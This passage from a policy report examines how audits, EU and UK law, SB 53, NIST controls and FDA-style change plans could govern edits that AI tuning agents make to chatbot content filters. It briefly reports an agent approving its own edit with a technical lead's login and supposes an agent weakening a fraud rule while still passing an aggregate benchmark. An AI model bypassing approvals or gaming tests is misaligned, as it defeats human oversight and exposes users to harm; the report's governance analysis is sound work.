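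The regulation's introductory recitals suggest how auditors could use that access. For chat functions built on language models, auditors should first judge whether the company's controls are adequate, then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. They can independently reproduce the company's accuracy figures or attack the system themselves. The documents they could consult include records of a system's "updates and versions". But the regulation doesn't require companies to record each edit, so auditors may have no record of some edits.

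A more basic weakness is that auditors must base their criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. Suppose those benchmarks require only an F1 of at least 0.9 across all harms. A tuning agent could weaken the rule on fraud, improve the one on spam and still meet the requirement. An auditor could criticise the benchmark, but if the company had met it, the conclusion would still be "positive with comments". The company would in effect be setting the test for its own audit, which is the same problem as letting the writer of a change set its acceptance test.

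Audits are also slow. The first audited period for ChatGPT begins in January 2027, and the auditor has up to a year from then to finish the report. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publication comes three months after the audit is completed. The public might not read about a bad edit made in January 2027 until the spring of 2028.

Under Article 40, vetted outside researchers can also obtain data from designated services to study risks to society and whether the measures against them work. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also use it to study how a filter's decisions changed over time, although a company can seek to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

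### Who counts as independent

The audit rules require more independence than any company has described for its filter edits. An auditing firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. The firm may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

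The Commission's examples of such services include third-party tests of how well a moderation system performs. If a company hires a firm in March 2027 to run hidden tests on its agent's edits, that firm can't begin the company's official audit until at least March 2028. This restriction is sound because the firm would otherwise be judging a safeguard it had helped operate. A company that wants outsiders to check edits during the year and audit the whole process at the end therefore needs two firms.

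These conditions cover business ties between organisations, but not the case where an auditor without such ties checks the edits with the same language model that wrote them. The audit could then repeat the filter's errors. Using another developer's model might not prevent this, because models share some errors even across developers. An auditor who uses AI should name the model in the report and test it on edits known to be bad.

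### Duties for the gravest harms

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, regulates AI models and systems whether or not they carry users' content. Its strictest requirements for record-keeping and human oversight apply to listed "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing. The list does not include chatbot content filters. The relevant duties fall on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

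A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. Its safety chapter covers risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and lists filtering inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. A company that signs it must keep an up-to-date description of its safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release. If the company has reason to think that its argument for a model's safety no longer holds, it must also revise its safety report on that model and send the revision to the EU's AI Office.

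A change the size of Anthropic's August update to its biology filter should at least lead a company to reconsider that argument. A tuning agent is a harder case because it could reach the same result through 40 edits, each too small to matter on its own. The version that the safety report describes would therefore be a good fixed baseline for later ones.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including how they judge whether their safeguards are adequate. If they materially modify the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. An ordinary filter edit would not change the framework, but letting an agent approve edits might, if the developer had promised in it that people would approve them. The law does not require an independent audit.

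The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers services on which users share content and services that search the web, so it applies to some chatbot functions but not others. A company must carry out a new risk assessment before making any "significant change" to the design or operation of its service, and must keep a written record of the assessment. The company is the first to judge whether a change is significant. In its December 2024 codes on illegal content, the regulator, Ofcom, asks large or riskier services to write internal content policies and set targets for both the speed and the accuracy of moderation. Setting both targets is sensible, because a company that measured only speed would have an incentive to automate approval.

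### Standards for changing a system

Computer security has for decades had detailed rules about who may change what. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology collects them in a catalogue called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, and private companies may adopt it by choice or because a government contract requires it.

Control AC-5 of NIST SP 800-53, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access permissions to match. Under its guidance, people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. For a filter, the agent's login should be able to save a draft but not approve it, release it or edit the log.

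AC-5 describes the duties of "individuals", a word that doesn't fit agents well. One agent may use several logins, and several agents may run on the same model. At Bashi AI, the software required approval from a second account, and an agent gave it using the technical lead's login. A company that applies AC-5 to a tuning agent has to separate the people or agents who act, as well as the accounts they use.

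Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change to control, review each proposal with explicit attention to its effects on security and privacy, document the decision, carry out only approved changes and keep the records for a set time. An optional addition requires testing before the change goes live. This is close to the full process a filter edit needs, and it works whether a person or an agent drafted the edit.

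The weak point is the first step, where a company decides which changes to control. It could control changes to program code but treat policy text as content, much as CrowdStrike released its software in stages but sent its detection rules to everyone at once. For a filter that takes its written policy as input, the controlled items should include the policy text, the threshold, the test labels and the acceptance test.

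ISO/IEC 25389, published in 2025, is an international standard for trust-and-safety work. It adopts a framework from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, with commitments on product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. A company can use it to check whether someone is responsible for its policies and whether it reviews how they work in practice. The standard covers the programme as a whole and does not prescribe an approver or a test for individual edits, so a company that follows it would still need a control like CM-3.

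### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, can approve planned changes to a device in advance instead of reviewing each one separately. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and wants to retrain it as new scanners come into use. A significant change to such a device would normally need a new application. Under a law passed in 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application.

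The agency's guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, including the performance a new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes as the plan describes without asking again. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application, even if it performs well in tests.

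A plan for a content filter could use the same structure. It might let the agent reword the sections on spam and insults, replace their examples and set their threshold anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. It would set the hidden test, the largest acceptable rise in missed harms, the stages of release and the conditions for rollback. The agent could work unattended within those limits, but anything about weapons, any new category and any change to the plan itself would go to a person. Such a plan follows the first view described earlier in this report, with a written boundary, and includes the third view's list of rules that the agent may not change.

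The comparison fails in several places, and the most serious is that no outside authority would review the plan for a filter. The agency examines the manufacturer's plan and can refuse it, but the company running a filter would write the plan, approve it and decide whether the agent had followed it. An internal committee with no responsibility for the product's growth would help, but it would still answer to the same executives.

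A scan also has a correct answer that doctors can usually establish later, whereas people can go on disagreeing about whether a joke is hateful. Attackers, unlike strokes, change what they do to get past the software, so a filter that met a performance limit in March may not perform as well in June. The agency also expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand, but an agent is most useful for problems that nobody foresaw.

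Even so, a plan would require a company to set the agent's limits before a complaint or a good-looking score creates pressure to loosen them. It would also give an auditor a clear standard for checking whether each edit was allowed.

### Reconstructing one edit

Suppose an auditor asks in 2028 about a March 2027 edit in which an agent added an exception for fiction to a chatbot's fraud rule. Suppose also that the service is designated and that its audit covers the filter. The table lists what the auditor would need and how far the rules above require the company to keep it.

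| Item | Status | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that triggered the edit | Good practice only | Article 15 requires totals of complaints, without links to edits |
| Old and new text | Good practice for most harms | The AI Act's code requires a current description of safeguards against systemic risks |
| Model and version of the agent | Good practice only | The company must explain to auditors how relevant algorithms interact |
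| Test results | Required in part | The company must give auditors the measurements that it uses to monitor compliance |
| Approver | Good practice only | CM-3 requires a documented decision, but mainly binds federal systems |
| Release dates | Good practice only | Auditors must allow for relevant changes to the service when they choose samples |
| Later reversals | Good practice only | Article 15 requires the number of moderation decisions reversed after complaints |

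Only the test results are close to a firm requirement, and a company could argue that a quick check on a draft was not a measurement of compliance. The company can therefore choose whether to keep most of the record, though keeping it takes little effort because software can save nearly all of it at release.

The record should identify the agent by its exact model version, its instructions and the data it could read, because the same model may draft a different edit from different complaints. The test results should include the version of the labelled examples and a list of the decisions that changed. If the agent also corrected labels, the record should keep the old ones. The approver's entry should name the person who decided and show what was on the screen at the time, or state that no person decided.

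The triggering cases are the hardest records to keep because they may contain private conversations, which users can ask a company to delete, or images that are illegal to possess. The company can instead keep the label, the category, the date and a digital fingerprint of the item. An auditor can then confirm that the case existed but can't judge whether the label was right, so a second person should check the label before the company deletes the material.

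The agent must not be able to alter these records. Park and colleagues recorded a fingerprint of their frozen policy. A company can do the same for each version and store the fingerprints with an outside party. If someone later altered the record of a version, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored one.

An auditor can't read every edit by an agent that makes 40 a day, or 14,600 a year. If the auditor checks 60 at random and finds no fault, up to 5% of the year's edits, or 730, could still be bad by the rule of three. A better plan is to read every edit that loosened a rule on a serious harm and sample the rest. The auditor should choose the edits from the complete log, because a company that chooses them will tend to choose good ones.

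For a few of the selected edits, the auditor should also rebuild the filter as it stood the day before the edit. Rerunning the test with the old text, the recorded model and the saved examples should give roughly the original result. If the company can't rebuild the old filter, perhaps because its supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor has to rely on the company's account of what the edit did.
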